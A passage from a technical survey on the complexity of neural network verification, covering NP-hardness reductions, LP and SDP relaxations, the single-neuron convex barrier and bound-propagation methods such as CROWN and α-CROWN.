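which is 1 if at least one literal is 1, and 0 if all three are 0. The output adds up the clauses, so it equals r exactly when the assignment satisfies the whole formula. A verifier that can tell whether any input produces the output r can therefore solve 3-SAT.

However, the inputs of a network can take any value between 0 and 1. Consider a formula with the two clauses (X or X or X) and (not X or not X or not X). No assignment satisfies both, but at x = 1/2 the literals of each clause add up to 1.5, so both clauses have the value 1. The network therefore needs an additional part that rules out fractional inputs. *Reluplex* computes

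$$\max(0, \epsilon - x) + \max(0, x - 1 + \epsilon)$$

for a small ε and requires the result to lie between 0 and ε, which is supposed to leave only inputs close to 0 or 1. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, point out that every x between 0 and 1 passes this test, including 1/2. They use |x − 1/2| − 1/2 instead, which takes two ReLUs and is zero only at x = 0 and x = 1. Katz and colleagues also repaired this step, in a slightly different way, in a later version of their article.

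The proof that the problem belongs to NP also had a gap. *Reluplex* uses the counterexample as the certificate, but a counterexample is a vector of real numbers, and the proof does not show that there is one with few enough digits to check quickly. Sälzer and Lange instead use the on/off state of each ReLU as the certificate. Once the states are fixed, the network is linear, and an LP can decide whether any allowed input produces both these states and a forbidden output. *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022), an expanded version of their article, also supplies the missing bound on the digits and extends the result to all piecewise linear activation functions.

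This certificate also leads to a simple exact algorithm that tries every combination of states. With k unstable neurons, it solves at most $2^k$ LPs, which is about a million for k = 20 and a trillion for k = 40. Verification therefore takes polynomial time if the number of unstable neurons is bounded by a constant, however large the rest of the network is.

### Small and noisy networks are hard too

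Restricting the architecture does not help much. Sälzer and Lange prove NP-hardness for networks with one hidden layer and one output,

$$y = \sum_{i=1}^{q} \left|x_i - \tfrac12\right| \;-\; \sum_{j=1}^{r} \max\big(0,\; 1 - s_j(x)\big),$$

where $s_j(x)$ is the sum of the literal values in clause j. The first sum is at most q/2 and reaches that value only if every input is 0 or 1. The second sum is a penalty that disappears only if every clause has literal values that add up to at least 1. So y can reach q/2 if and only if the formula is satisfiable. As a robustness query, let the correct class have the constant logit q/2 and the rival class the logit y. The smallest margin is then zero if the formula is satisfiable and positive otherwise. Sälzer and Lange also show that the problem stays NP-hard when all weights and biases come from a set of just three numbers: zero, any positive number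 and any negative number.

One might still hope that hard networks depend on carefully chosen weights, and that a little random noise would make them easy. Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, shows that it does not. His network has one hidden layer with four ReLUs per clause, apart from one inactive unit that the noise model requires. Its largest output over the box $[0,1]^q$ is exactly

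$$\frac{r - u}{3},$$

where u is the smallest number of clauses that any assignment leaves unsatisfied. An earlier theorem by Håstad implies that it is NP-hard to distinguish satisfiable formulas from formulas in which every assignment violates at least a tenth of the clauses. The largest output is r/3 in the first case and at most 3r/10 in the second, so the gap between them grows with the size of the formula.

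This gap is large enough that when Soltanalian adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of $2^{-11}$, about 0.0005, to every weight and bias, the correct answer to the query stays the same with probability at least $1 - e^{-r/8}$. Unless randomised algorithms can solve every problem in NP in polynomial time, no complete verifier has a polynomial expected running time on the noisy versions of all networks. The theorem allows an adversary to design the network before the noise is added, so it does not imply that trained networks are usually hard to verify.

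### Approximating the smallest perturbation

A verifier can also look for the largest radius within which no adversarial example exists. An approximate answer would be useful here if its error had a known limit. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, define the approximation ratio as the true smallest perturbation divided by the radius that the algorithm certifies. For perturbations measured by the sum of absolute changes to the inputs (the ℓ1 norm), they prove that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a ratio of

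$$(1 - o(1)) \ln n$$

unless P = NP. The o(1) term goes to zero as n grows. For scale, ln n is about 9.2 for 10,000 neurons.

The paper's reduction starts from Set Cover, the problem of finding the fewest sets that together contain every element of a collection. Set Cover has the same logarithmic limit on approximation. The paper does not prove a similar result for the ℓ∞ or ℓ2 norms.

Practical results are much better than this limit. On small networks, Weng and colleagues' two fast methods certified radii within a factor of two to three of the exact answer and ran more than 10,000 times faster than the exact solver.

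### Networks with few inputs

In the reductions from 3-SAT, the number of inputs grows with the formula, but many networks that control machines have only a few inputs. *Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks*, by Ferlez and Shoukry, proves that when the number of inputs, d, is fixed, two types of network can be verified in time polynomial in the number of neurons. These are networks with one hidden layer and "two-level lattice" networks, which combine linear functions through minima and maxima.

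The proof for one hidden layer is geometric. Each hidden neuron switches between active and inactive along a hyperplane in the input space. A total of h hyperplanes cut a d-dimensional space into at most

$$\sum_{i=0}^{d} \binom{h}{i}$$

regions, which grows like $h^d$ for fixed d. The network is linear in each region, so an LP for each output constraint settles that region. With 100 hidden neurons and two inputs, there are at most 5,051 regions, although 100 neurons have $2^{100}$ on/off patterns. With five inputs, the limit rises to about 79 million. The digit classifier has 784 inputs, and the bound for its first hidden layer alone is the full $2^{100}$.

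Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, extend the enumeration to deeper networks by dividing each region again at every layer. For H hidden layers with at most h neurons each, the running time is

$$h^{Hd} \cdot \mathrm{poly}(B),$$

where B is the number of bits needed to write down the network and the constraints. This is polynomial for fixed H and d, but the exponent can be large. For a network with five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 neurons, the first factor is $50^{30}$, or about $10^{51}$.

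A better algorithm would keep d out of the exponent of h. Its running time would be some function of d, however large, multiplied by a fixed power of the network size. Froese and colleagues show that no such algorithm exists under standard assumptions, even for one hidden layer, which answers a question that researchers had posed as an open problem in 2025. They start from a graph whose nodes have k colours and ask whether it contains one node of each colour such that every two of them share an edge. The network has only k inputs, one for each colour, and the value of an input encodes a choice of node. Each node gets a number such that all sums of two numbers differ, so the sum of two inputs identifies the pair of nodes. The largest output of the network is

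$$k + \frac{k(k-1)}{2}$$

if the graph contains such a group, and at least 1 lower if it does not.

Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which states that 3-SAT with q variables takes time exponential in q, this reduction makes the enumeration essentially optimal. For a fixed number of layers, the exponent of the running time must grow in proportion to d. If the number of layers can grow, deciding whether the output is ever positive is NP-hard even for networks with a single input. The number of linear pieces in a deep network can grow exponentially with the number of layers, so a small input space does not guarantee a small number of cases.

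### MILPs and QCQPs

MILPs and QCQPs are NP-hard even without neural networks, because both can express a 3-SAT formula directly. The clause (X₁ or X₂ or not X₃) becomes

$$x_1 + x_2 + (1 - x_3) \ge 1, \qquad x_i \in \{0, 1\}.$$

This is a MILP, and every MILP is also a QCQP. Verification and MILP are both NP-complete as yes/no questions, so using a MILP for verification doesn't introduce a harder type of problem.

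General QCQPs can express problems that may be harder than anything in NP. One is verifying a network when its weights are uncertain as well as its inputs, for example because of hardware faults. The constraints then multiply unknown weights by unknown neuron values. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) proves that this problem is as hard as deciding whether an arbitrary system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. This holds even for networks without ReLUs, which LPs can verify in polynomial time if the weights are fixed. The QCQPs in ordinary verification stay within NP because fixing the state of each ReLU turns them into LPs.

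### LPs, SDPs and the number of digits

An LP can be solved in polynomial time in the bit model, which counts every operation on a single bit and measures a problem's size by the number of bits in its data. This holds because LP solutions never need too many digits. *How do exponential size solutions arise in semidefinite programming?* (Pataki and Touzov, 2021) gives the classical bound that if an LP with N variables and integer data has a feasible point, then it has one that takes at most $2N^2 \log N$ times as many bits as the data.

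SDPs have no such bound. Khachiyan's example is a chain of squares,

$$x_1 \ge x_2^2, \quad x_2 \ge x_3^2, \quad \dots, \quad x_{q-1} \ge x_q^2, \quad x_q \ge 2.$$

Each quadratic inequality is a small semidefinite constraint, because

$$\begin{pmatrix} x_i & x_{i+1} \\ x_{i+1} & 1 \end{pmatrix} \succeq 0 \quad\text{holds exactly when}\quad x_i \ge x_{i+1}^2.$$

Squaring a number doubles its number of bits, so $x_1$ has to be at least $2^{2^{q-1}}$. This number has 155 decimal digits with 10 variables and more than 160 million with 30, although the problem fits on a page. An algorithm that writes out a solution in ordinary notation therefore cannot run in polynomial time on this family.

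It is not known whether a polynomial-time algorithm can decide if an SDP has a feasible point. The problem is unlikely to be NP-complete, because *A note on the computational complexity of the moment-SOS hierarchy* (2023) reports that SDP feasibility is in NP if and only if it is in coNP. If it were NP-complete, NP would equal coNP, which most researchers do not expect.

An algorithm can find the optimum of an SDP to any chosen accuracy in polynomial time if the feasible set fits inside a ball of known radius and contains another ball that is not too small. If the SDP has equality constraints, the inner ball lies within the subspace they define. *On semidefinite programming characterizations of the numerical radius and its dual norm* (2023) attributes the first such theorem to Grötschel, Lovász and Schrijver, who used the ellipsoid method, and a later version for interior-point methods to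 de Klerk and Vallentin.

In the basic SDP relaxation of a network, the first condition always holds. The input constraints bound the diagonal entries for the inputs. For a neuron with pre-activation y and output z, the ReLU equation gives P[z²] = P[zy], and positive semidefiniteness implies P[z²] ≤ P[y²]. Each layer can therefore enlarge the entries only by a factor that depends on its weights and biases. The number of digits grows roughly in proportion to the depth, whereas in Khachiyan's chain it doubles at every step.

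The second condition can fail, for example, when a neuron is inactive for every allowed input and the SDP includes its output bounds, which are both zero. The neuron's diagonal entry in the matrix must then be zero, so no feasible matrix has only positive eigenvalues. Removing the neuron's variable from the SDP fixes this, but other constraints can cause the same failure.

The open question about feasibility matters little for verification, because any allowed input provides a feasible matrix $vv^\top$, where $v$ is a vector containing 1 followed by the neuron values the network computes on that input. Verification also doesn't require the exact optimum, since by weak duality any dual feasible solution gives a valid bound.

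### The best proven running times

Theorists have reduced the guaranteed running times for both classes well below those of textbook methods. The results depend on the matrix multiplication exponent ω, where multiplying two N × N matrices takes about $N^\omega$ operations. The exponent is 3 for the school method and about 2.37 for the best known algorithm.

For LPs, Cohen, Lee and Song proved in 2019 that an algorithm can solve a problem with N non-negative variables and at most N equality constraints in about

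$$N^\omega \log(N/\delta)$$

operations at the current value of ω, where δ is the relative accuracy. Solving the LP therefore takes hardly more time than multiplying two dense matrices of the same order.

For SDPs, Jiang, Kathuria, Lee, Padmanabhan and Song proved a bound in 2020 of about

$$\sqrt{N}\,\left(mN^2 + m^\omega + N^\omega\right)\log(1/\delta),$$

where N is the order of the matrix variable and m is the number of constraints. The factor $\sqrt N \log(1/\delta)$ is the number of interior-point iterations. The term $mN^2$ is the size of m dense constraint matrices, and the two powers of ω are the cost of inverting matrices of order m and N.

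The basic SDP relaxation has N = n + 1 and at most about 4n constraints, so the bound grows like $n^{3.5}$. The triangle LP has a few variables per neuron, including the slack variables that turn inequalities into equations, so its bound grows like $n^{2.37}$. Doubling the number of neurons increases the LP bound about fivefold and the SDP bound about elevenfold. The SDP bound is pessimistic because a network's constraint matrices are mostly zeros. However, adding constraints quickly makes it worse. With one constraint for every pair of neurons, m is about n²/2 and the bound grows like $n^{5.24}$, so doubling the neurons multiplies it by about 38.

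Practical solvers do not reach these bounds. Matrix multiplication with an exponent near 2.37 has such large constant factors that it is faster only for matrices far larger than any computer can store, so numerical libraries use cubic methods or modest improvements on them. The LP algorithm also saves time by taking many short steps and updating an approximate inverse between them. Commercial solvers instead take fewer, longer steps and compute a new factorisation for each. They also use the sparsity of large LPs to skip most of the arithmetic included in the dense bound.

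### A convex problem that is NP-hard

It is tempting to conclude that convex problems are easy and nonconvex ones hard. The exact convex form of verification in *A Unified View of SDP-based Neural Network Verification through Completely Positive Programming* is a counterexample. It writes each pre-activation as the difference of two non-negative numbers,

$$y = \lambda^+ - \lambda^-, \qquad \lambda^+ \ge 0, \quad \lambda^- \ge 0, \qquad \lambda^+\lambda^- = 0.$$

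The last condition allows at most one of the two to be positive, so $\lambda^+$ is the output of the ReLU. Slack variables, which are also non-negative, turn the limits on the input into equations. The vector λ collects all these variables, and a matrix Λ has one entry for each product of two of them. Every linear equation $a^\top\lambda = \beta$ then appears twice:

$$a^\top\lambda = \beta, \qquad \mathrm{Tr}(aa^\top\Lambda) = \beta^2.$$

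The ReLU condition becomes the linear constraint $\Lambda[\lambda^+\lambda^-] = 0$. Finally, the matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix} \Lambda & \lambda \\ \lambda^\top & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

has to be completely positive, i.e. a sum of matrices $vv^\top$ in which every v has only non-negative entries. The set of completely positive matrices is convex, and all the other constraints are linear.

The averaging picture of the SDP helps explain why this form is exact. The matrix is again a table of averages over random draws, but now every draw is a non-negative vector. The two versions of each linear equation force $a^\top\lambda$ to have mean β and mean square β², so its variance is zero and every draw satisfies the equation. The product $\lambda^+\lambda^-$ is never negative and its mean is zero, so it is zero in every draw. Each draw is therefore an actual run of the network on an allowed input, and the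 average margin over such runs cannot be lower than the smallest margin.

In an SDP, the paired equations have the same effect, but a draw may contain negative numbers. Positive and negative values of $\lambda^+\lambda^-$ can cancel, so the draws need not be runs of the network. This cancellation causes the gap between the SDP and the exact problem.

All the difficulty of verification is now in the requirement that the matrix be completely positive. A computer can check in polynomial time whether a matrix is positive semidefinite. If it could also check complete positivity in polynomial time, then under suitable conditions like those for SDPs, the ellipsoid method could verify every network in polynomial time, and P would equal NP. Convexity makes every local optimum global, but an algorithm also needs an efficient way to recognise feasible points.

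The natural relaxation requires the matrix to be positive semidefinite with no negative entries. This is equivalent to complete positivity for matrices up to order 4, but weaker from order 5 onward. Parrilo constructed a sequence of increasingly tight conditions that converges to complete positivity. Each condition can be expressed as an SDP, but the SDPs grow at every step.

### No polynomial-time relaxation is always exact

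Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time procedure can turn every network into an LP or SDP whose optimum equals the network's true maximum. For Soltanalian's network, that optimum would be r/3 if the formula is satisfiable and at most 3r/10 otherwise. Solving the LP or SDP to an accuracy better than r/60 would therefore distinguish the two cases, which is NP-hard. For SDPs, this argument assumes that the feasible set meets the two ball conditions. The argument also applies to any fixed step of Parrilo's sequence and to any other polynomial-time method of tightening a relaxation. It does not rule out exactness on particular networks or exact LPs of exponential size.

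The same numbers limit how good an inexact bound can be. If a polynomial-time upper bound always stayed below 10/9 of the true maximum, it would be below r/3 for every formula of the second kind, and would again distinguish the two cases. So unless P = NP, every polynomial-time upper bound is at least 11% too high on some network. Froese and colleagues prove that no multiplicative guarantee is possible. Subtracting a constant from the output of their clique network makes its maximum 1 in one case and at most 0 in the other, so an approximation within any factor would have to get the sign right, and the sign of a robustness margin determines whether the network is robust.

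A very small network shows this looseness in both relaxations. Soltanalian notes that the function

$$\sum_{\text{edges } \{i,j\}} |x_i - x_j|, \qquad 0 \le x_i \le 1,$$

needs two ReLUs per edge of a graph, and that its maximum is the solution of another NP-hard problem, MAX-CUT, which asks for a division of the nodes into two groups with as many edges as possible between them. Take a graph of three nodes that are all connected to each other. Any division leaves at least one edge inside a group, so the maximum is 2. The triangle LP allows every edge to contribute 1 at $x_1 = x_2 = x_3 = 1/2$ and gives a bound of 3. In the basic SDP relaxation, each input is a vector in a ball of radius 1/2, and each edge contributes the distance between two vectors. The best arrangement is an equilateral triangle with sides of √3/2, so the bound is 3√3/2, or about 2.60.

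The SDP is tighter here, but both relaxations take polynomial time, so knowing the complexity class is not enough to decide whether the tighter bound is worth the extra computation. For the basic relaxations, the best proven bounds on running time differ by a factor of about $n^{1.1}$, or roughly 2,500 at 1,000 neurons, ignoring constant factors.

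## What a linear relaxation costs to solve

A single triangle LP for a network with a thousand neurons is a small problem, but verifying one image is slow because it requires solving thousands of them. Most current verifiers therefore skip the LP solver and compute a slightly weaker bound from a few matrix products.

### One interior-point iteration

Suppose every hidden neuron is unstable, so that the LP consists only of inequalities $Ax \le b$ in the n neuron values. At the current point, inequality i has a slack of $s_i = b_i - a_i^\top x$. Let S be the diagonal matrix of these slacks. The Newton step Δx then solves

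$$A^\top S^{-2} A\,\Delta x = -\left(t\,c + A^\top S^{-1}\mathbf 1\right).$$

The solver computes the n × n matrix on the left, factors it into a triangular matrix times its transpose (a Cholesky factorisation), and finds Δx by two substitutions. For a dense matrix, the factorisation takes about n³/3 operations and the substitutions take far fewer. For the digit classifier, with n = 984, the factorisation takes about 0.3 billion operations, or a fraction of a second on a laptop. At n = 100,000, it takes about 3 × 10¹⁴ operations, and the matrix alone fills 80 gigabytes.

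In a deep network, however, most of the matrix is zero. The entry for two neurons is non-zero only if they appear together in some inequality, and the inequalities for a neuron contain only that neuron and the layer before it. So all non-zero entries are between neurons in the same layer or in adjacent layers. The factorisation keeps this pattern and can work through the layers one at a time, so with L layers of h neurons each, the work is proportional to Lh³ instead of L³h³.

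For a digit classifier with nine hidden layers of 500 neurons, the dense factorisation takes about 49 billion operations and the layered one about 3 billion. The layered factorisation saves little on a network with one or two hidden layers. Since an interior-point method usually needs 10 to 50 iterations, even the nine-layer LP takes only seconds to solve.

### The simplex method and warm starts

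The main alternative is the simplex method, which moves along the edges of the feasible set from one corner to a better one. Each move, called a pivot, replaces one of the inequalities that hold with equality at the current corner. Lu and Yang (2025), in *An Overview of GPU-based First-Order Methods for Linear Programming and Extensions*, note that the method takes exponential time in the worst case but performs very well in practice. The classic worst-case example is a slightly distorted cube with n variables and 2n inequalities, on which a standard pivot rule visits all 2ⁿ corners. On ordinary problems, the number of pivots is usually a small multiple of the number of constraints.

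The simplex method suits verification because it can reuse an old solution. The bounding LPs for the neurons of one layer have the same feasible set and differ only in the objective, so the best corner for one neuron is a feasible starting corner for the next, and often a good one. If the verifier adds an inequality, the old corner may no longer be feasible, but the old dual solution remains feasible for the dual problem, and the dual simplex method can continue from there. An old solution helps an interior-point method much less, because the old optimum lies on the boundary of the feasible set, where the barrier is infinite.

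### Two LPs for every unstable neuron

Computing the tightest pre-activation bounds that the triangle relaxation allows requires solving two LPs per neuron, except in the first hidden layer and for neurons that a faster method has already proved stable. The LPs have to run layer by layer because the triangles in one layer depend on the bounds for the layers before it.

For L hidden layers of width h, a bounding LP in layer l contains l layers and takes about lh³ operations per iteration. With 2h such LPs in each layer, the total is about

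$$\sum_{l=1}^{L} 2h \cdot l h^3 \;\approx\; L^2h^4$$

operations, times the number of iterations. One margin LP takes Lh³ per iteration, so the pre-activation bounds multiply the work by roughly the number of hidden neurons.

Salman and colleagues give a sense of what this means in practice. They count about 10,000 LPs per image for a network with 10,000 neurons. At 10 seconds per LP, ten images take a million seconds, or more than 11 days on one processor. (They count one LP per neuron here. Separate LPs for the lower and upper bounds would double the figure.)

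Computing tight bounds can still save time overall if an exact solver runs afterwards. *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* (2018) describes this trade-off in a MILP verifier that can compute its pre-activation bounds by LP or by simple interval arithmetic. Using LP made the MILP slower to build but easier to solve, and solving time seemed to depend mainly on the number of unstable neurons.

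### The single-neuron barrier

Salman and colleagues wanted to know how much better verification would get if computing time were no object. They compared three ways of using the triangle relaxation:

- LP-GREEDY computes every bound by a fast heuristic and never calls an LP solver.
- LP-LAST takes its pre-activation bounds from the heuristic but solves the final margin LPs exactly.
- LP-ALL solves LPs for every pre-activation bound and for the margins.

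LP-ALL gives the best bound possible when each ReLU is relaxed separately. It was compared with a gradient attack and an exact MILP solver with a time limit of one hour.

The networks classified either handwritten digits (MNIST) or small colour photographs (CIFAR-10). Some were fully connected, with between one and nine hidden layers, and others were convolutional. Salman and colleagues trained them in three ways: normally, on adversarial examples, or with a robust method that minimises a bound from the LP's dual. The experiments took more than 22 CPU-years for around 100 million jobs on a cluster of 1,000 machines, or about 7 CPU-seconds per job.

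The table gives bounds on the robust error of the digit classifier with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. Robust error is the share of test images for which some allowed perturbation leads to a wrong answer. The attack gives a lower bound, and the two LP columns give upper bounds because they include every image that the method could not certify.

| Training | ε | Attack | MILP | LP-ALL | LP-GREEDY |
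|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.02 | 10.06% | 10.16–13.48% | 26.41% | 35.11% |
| Normal | 0.03 | 20.37% | 20.43–48.67% | 65.70% | 75.85% |
| Adversarial | 0.1 | 15.86% | 16.25–34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| Robust (LP dual) | 0.1 | 13.39% | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |

In the top row, the MILP solver proved all but 13.48% of the images robust, whereas LP-ALL left 26.41% uncertified. The network is therefore robust on about 13% of the images, but no method of this kind can prove it. Solving all the LPs certified 9% more images than the heuristic but was still far from the exact answer. The robustly trained network is the exception, with LP-ALL within 3 percentage points of the exact error.

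Salman and colleagues also searched for the largest radius that each method could certify, on ten images per dataset. The LPs helped most in deep networks. On the adversarially trained network with nine layers of 500 neurons, the heuristic certified an average radius of 0.0208, LP-LAST 0.0220 and LP-ALL 0.0285. Most of LP-ALL's 37% improvement over the heuristic thus came from the pre-activation bounds. But the attack needed an average radius of 0.129, which is 4.5 times what LP-ALL could certify. Salman and colleagues call the improvement insignificant, which is fair relative to that gap, although a 37% larger radius could matter to someone certifying a particular network.

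The barrier also applies to methods that start from the exact problem and take its dual. Such a dual assigns a multiplier to each ReLU equation and then minimises over each neuron separately. The function it minimises is linear in the neuron's input and output, so it has the same minimum over the graph of a ReLU as over the triangle around it. Salman and colleagues prove that the best bound from this dual therefore equals the LP optimum.

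In *The Cost of Relaxation*, Papamichail, Varsos and colleagues (2026) prove upper and lower bounds on the largest distance between a network's true output and its output when every ReLU is relaxed. Both bounds grow exponentially with depth, and they saw the same growth in the distance on 30 random networks. On two image classifiers, the distance grew linearly with the radius of the input region.

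### Linear inequalities beyond the barrier

The barrier applies only if the constraints on each ReLU involve just its pre-activation y and its output z. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* builds on earlier work by Anderson and colleagues and avoids the barrier by using inequalities that also contain the neuron's individual inputs.

Write the pre-activation as $y = w^\top x + b$, and let a be the neuron's on/off variable from the MILP. Each input $x_i$ has a known range. Let $p_i$ be the end of the range at which $w_i x_i$ is smallest, and $q_i$ the end at which it is largest. Then for every subset I of the inputs,

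$$z \;\le\; \sum_{i \in I} w_i\big(x_i - p_i(1 - a)\big) \;+\; a\Big(b + \sum_{i \notin I} w_i q_i\Big).$$

With a = 1, the right side is y with some of its terms replaced by their largest values, so it is at least y. With a = 0, it is a sum of non-negative terms. The inequality is therefore valid in both states. Taking all the inputs for I gives the MILP's constraint $z \le y - l(1 - a)$, and taking none gives $z \le ua$. The other subsets give new constraints. In the two-neuron example, $I = \{2\}$ gives $z_1 \le x_2 + \varepsilon$, one of the inequalities that closed the gap completely.

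A neuron with d inputs has 2ᵈ such inequalities, but the solver can find the most violated one at a given point in time proportional to d. For each input, it picks the smaller of $w_i(x_i - p_i(1 - a))$ and $a\,w_i q_i$. A cutting-plane method solves the LP, adds the most violated inequality for each neuron, and solves again starting from the previous solution. Every round makes the LP larger, and there are two LPs per neuron, so the extra rounds add considerable time. *Scaling the Convex Barrier with Sparse Dual Algorithms* (2021) used the commercial solver Gurobi for this, and in one setting it solved all the ordinary LPs first and then added a single cut.

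Other inequalities constrain several neurons in the same layer jointly. A group of k neurons can have up to 2ᵏ on/off patterns, so describing a group exactly is practical only when k is small.

### CROWN: a bound without an LP solver

By weak duality, any feasible point of the LP's dual gives a valid bound, and bound propagation constructs such a point directly. CROWN, a method Huan Zhang and colleagues published in 2018, keeps the upper line of each unstable ReLU's triangle but uses only one lower line, z ≥ αy, with a slope α between 0 and 1. It sets α to 1 if u > −l and to 0 otherwise, because that leaves less area between the line and the ReLU than the other of these two slopes would.

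As an example, take the two-neuron layer from before with ε = 1,

$$z_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2), \qquad z_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2),$$

and add a second hidden layer and a margin f:

$$z_3 = \mathrm{ReLU}(z_1 + z_2 - 1), \qquad z_4 = \mathrm{ReLU}(z_1 - z_2), \qquad f = z_3 - z_4 + 1.75.$$

The true minimum of f is 0.75, so the network is robust.

The pre-activations come first. Those in the first layer, $y_1$ and $y_2$, range from −2 to 2. For an upper bound on $y_3 = z_1 + z_2 - 1$, replace both outputs by their upper lines:

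$$y_3 \;\le\; \tfrac12(x_1 + x_2) + 1 + \tfrac12(x_1 - x_2) + 1 - 1 \;=\; x_1 + 1 \;\le\; 2.$$

The constraints $z_1 \ge 0$ and $z_2 \ge 0$ give a lower bound of −1. The same steps show that $y_4 = z_1 - z_2$ lies between −2 and 2.

Now the backward pass can start from the margin. It replaces each neuron by its lower line if the coefficient is positive and by its upper line if the coefficient is negative, so the result is never larger than f. Here $z_3$ has a positive coefficient, and its bounds of −1 and 2 give it a slope of 1. The coefficient of $z_4$ is negative, so its upper line, $\tfrac12 y_4 + 1$, takes its place:

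$$f \;\ge\; y_3 - \left(\tfrac12 y_4 + 1\right) + 1.75 \;=\; \tfrac12 z_1 + \tfrac32 z_2 - 0.25.$$

Both coefficients are now positive, and the slopes in the first layer are 0, so f ≥ −0.25. In general, the result is a linear function of the inputs. Its minimum over the box is its value at the centre minus ε times the sum of the absolute values of its coefficients. In this example only the constant −0.25 remains, so CROWN cannot prove that the network is robust.

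Salman and colleagues show how these coefficients correspond to the dual of the LP. Let λ be the prices on the outputs of a layer and μ the prices on its pre-activations. Starting from the negative of the output coefficients, the pass alternates between

$$\mu = \overline{a}\,\max(\lambda, 0) + \underline{a}\,\min(\lambda, 0) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \lambda = W^\top\mu,$$

where $\overline a$ and $\underline a$ are the slopes of the upper and lower lines, W contains the weights that lead into the layer, and the second step gives λ for the layer before. This always produces a feasible dual point. An LP solver would search for the best prices, while CROWN takes the ones that a simple rule supplies.

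### α-CROWN: better slopes by gradient ascent

Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so a verifier can treat the slopes as variables and look for the best ones. *Fast and Complete* (2020) introduced this method, which is now known as α-CROWN. With a free slope α for $z_3$, the backward pass in the example gives

$$f \;\ge\; \left(\alpha - \tfrac12\right)z_1 + \left(\alpha + \tfrac12\right)z_2 + 0.75 - \alpha.$$

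At α = 1/2, the first term disappears and f ≥ z₂ + 0.25 ≥ 0.25, which proves robustness. At α = 0 and α = 1, the bound is −0.25, so neither of CROWN's two choices would have proved it.

An LP solver could not have proved a better bound with the same pre-activation bounds, because the point $x = (0, 0)$ with $z_1 = 1$, $z_2 = z_3 = 0$ and $z_4 = 1.5$ lies in every triangle and has a margin of 0.25. In general, α-CROWN with fixed pre-activation bounds cannot exceed the LP optimum. But the pre-activation bounds also come from backward passes with their own slopes, and improving those slopes gives smaller triangles. α-CROWN can therefore reach a better final bound than an LP built on the original triangles.

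On a real network, α-CROWN uses backpropagation, as in training, to compute the gradient of the bound with respect to all the slopes, and takes a few dozen gradient steps.

The same scheme can handle the extra inequalities of the previous section. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) assigns each added inequality a multiplier γ, which enters the backward pass along with the slopes. Any γ ≥ 0 and any choice of slopes give a lower bound on the optimum of the LP that includes these inequalities, so this method doesn't need an LP solver either.

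### Cost in depth and width

Interval propagation takes less computation than CROWN. It keeps only a lower and an upper limit for every neuron and combines them as if the neurons varied independently. This needs two matrix-vector products per layer, or about Lh² operations for the whole network. In the example, $z_1$ and $z_2$ each lie between 0 and 2, so interval propagation gives $y_3$ an upper limit of 3, whereas CROWN gives 2 and the true maximum is 1.

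A CROWN pass for one margin also takes about Lh² operations. Computing the pre-activation bounds takes more, about L²h³ operations in total, because each of the h neurons in layer l needs a pass back through l layers. Salman and colleagues likewise note that the time is quadratic in the number of layers.

The table gives the work to compute all the pre-activation bounds of a network with L layers of width h, ignoring constant factors. T is the number of gradient steps, and J is the number of interior-point iterations per LP.

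| Method | Operations | L = 9, h = 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Interval propagation | Lh² | 2 million |
| CROWN | L²h³ | 10 billion |
| α-CROWN | T · L²h³ | T · 10 billion |
| Two LPs per neuron | J · L²h⁴ | J · 5 trillion |

With 20 iterations per LP, the LPs take about 10,000 times as much work as CROWN, and a few hundred times as much as α-CROWN with 50 steps. Warm starts, stable neurons and the sparse weights of convolutional layers change these ratios, but they would have to shrink the second one by a factor of several hundred for the LPs to take as little work as α-CROWN.

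### GPUs and first-order LP solvers

The difference in running time can be larger than the difference in operation counts, because bound propagation runs well on graphics processors (GPUs). A GPU can compute the backward passes for all the neurons in a layer as one product of large matrices, doing thousands of the multiplications at once. It can also process several images, or several cases of a branch-and-bound search, in the same batch.

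Conventional LP solvers gain little from GPUs. Each simplex pivot depends on the result of the last one, and sparse factorisation also has many steps that must run in order. Lu and Yang compared GPUs with CPUs on matrices from 383 standard test problems. For multiplying a sparse matrix by a vector, the GPU's advantage grew with problem size. For Cholesky factorisation, the advantage was smaller and varied by problem, and for the related LDL factorisation there was hardly any on average. *cuPDLP.jl* (2023) reports that commercial companies' early attempts to speed up their LP solvers with GPUs failed for this reason.

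PDLP is an LP solver that avoids factorisation. It keeps a primal point x and a dual point y and improves them in turn. For the problem of minimising $c^\top x$ subject to $Ax \ge b$ and limits on each variable, the basic step is

$$x^+ = \Pi\big(x - \tau(c - A^\top y)\big), \qquad y^+ = \max\big(0,\; y + \sigma(b - A(2x^+ - x))\big),$$

where τ and σ are step sizes and Π moves each variable back inside its limits. The only expensive operations are products with A and its transpose. PDLP adds restarts and rescaling to make this converge faster. cuPDLP.jl runs the method on a GPU, and *cuPDLP+* (2025) is a later and faster version. It points to applications with LPs of up to billions of variables and constraints.

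These are solvers for general LPs, and verification would suit them in one respect, because an approximate dual solution is easy to correct. Every neuron has known limits $l_j \le x_j \le u_j$, so for any y ≥ 0 the number

$$b^\top y + \sum_j \min(r_j l_j,\; r_j u_j), \qquad r = c - A^\top y,$$

is a valid lower bound, however rough the solution is.

Researchers in verification have instead written first-order solvers structured around the layers of a network. α-CROWN, for example, maximises over dual points by gradient steps. *Scaling the Convex Barrier with Sparse Dual Algorithms* presents two more solvers for the LP with exponentially many inequalities. One of them, Active Set, keeps only a small selection of the inequalities at a time. The paper compares its solvers on a single GPU with Gurobi on a CPU, and it includes a CPU-only version of its solvers to separate the effect of the algorithm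 from that of the hardware.

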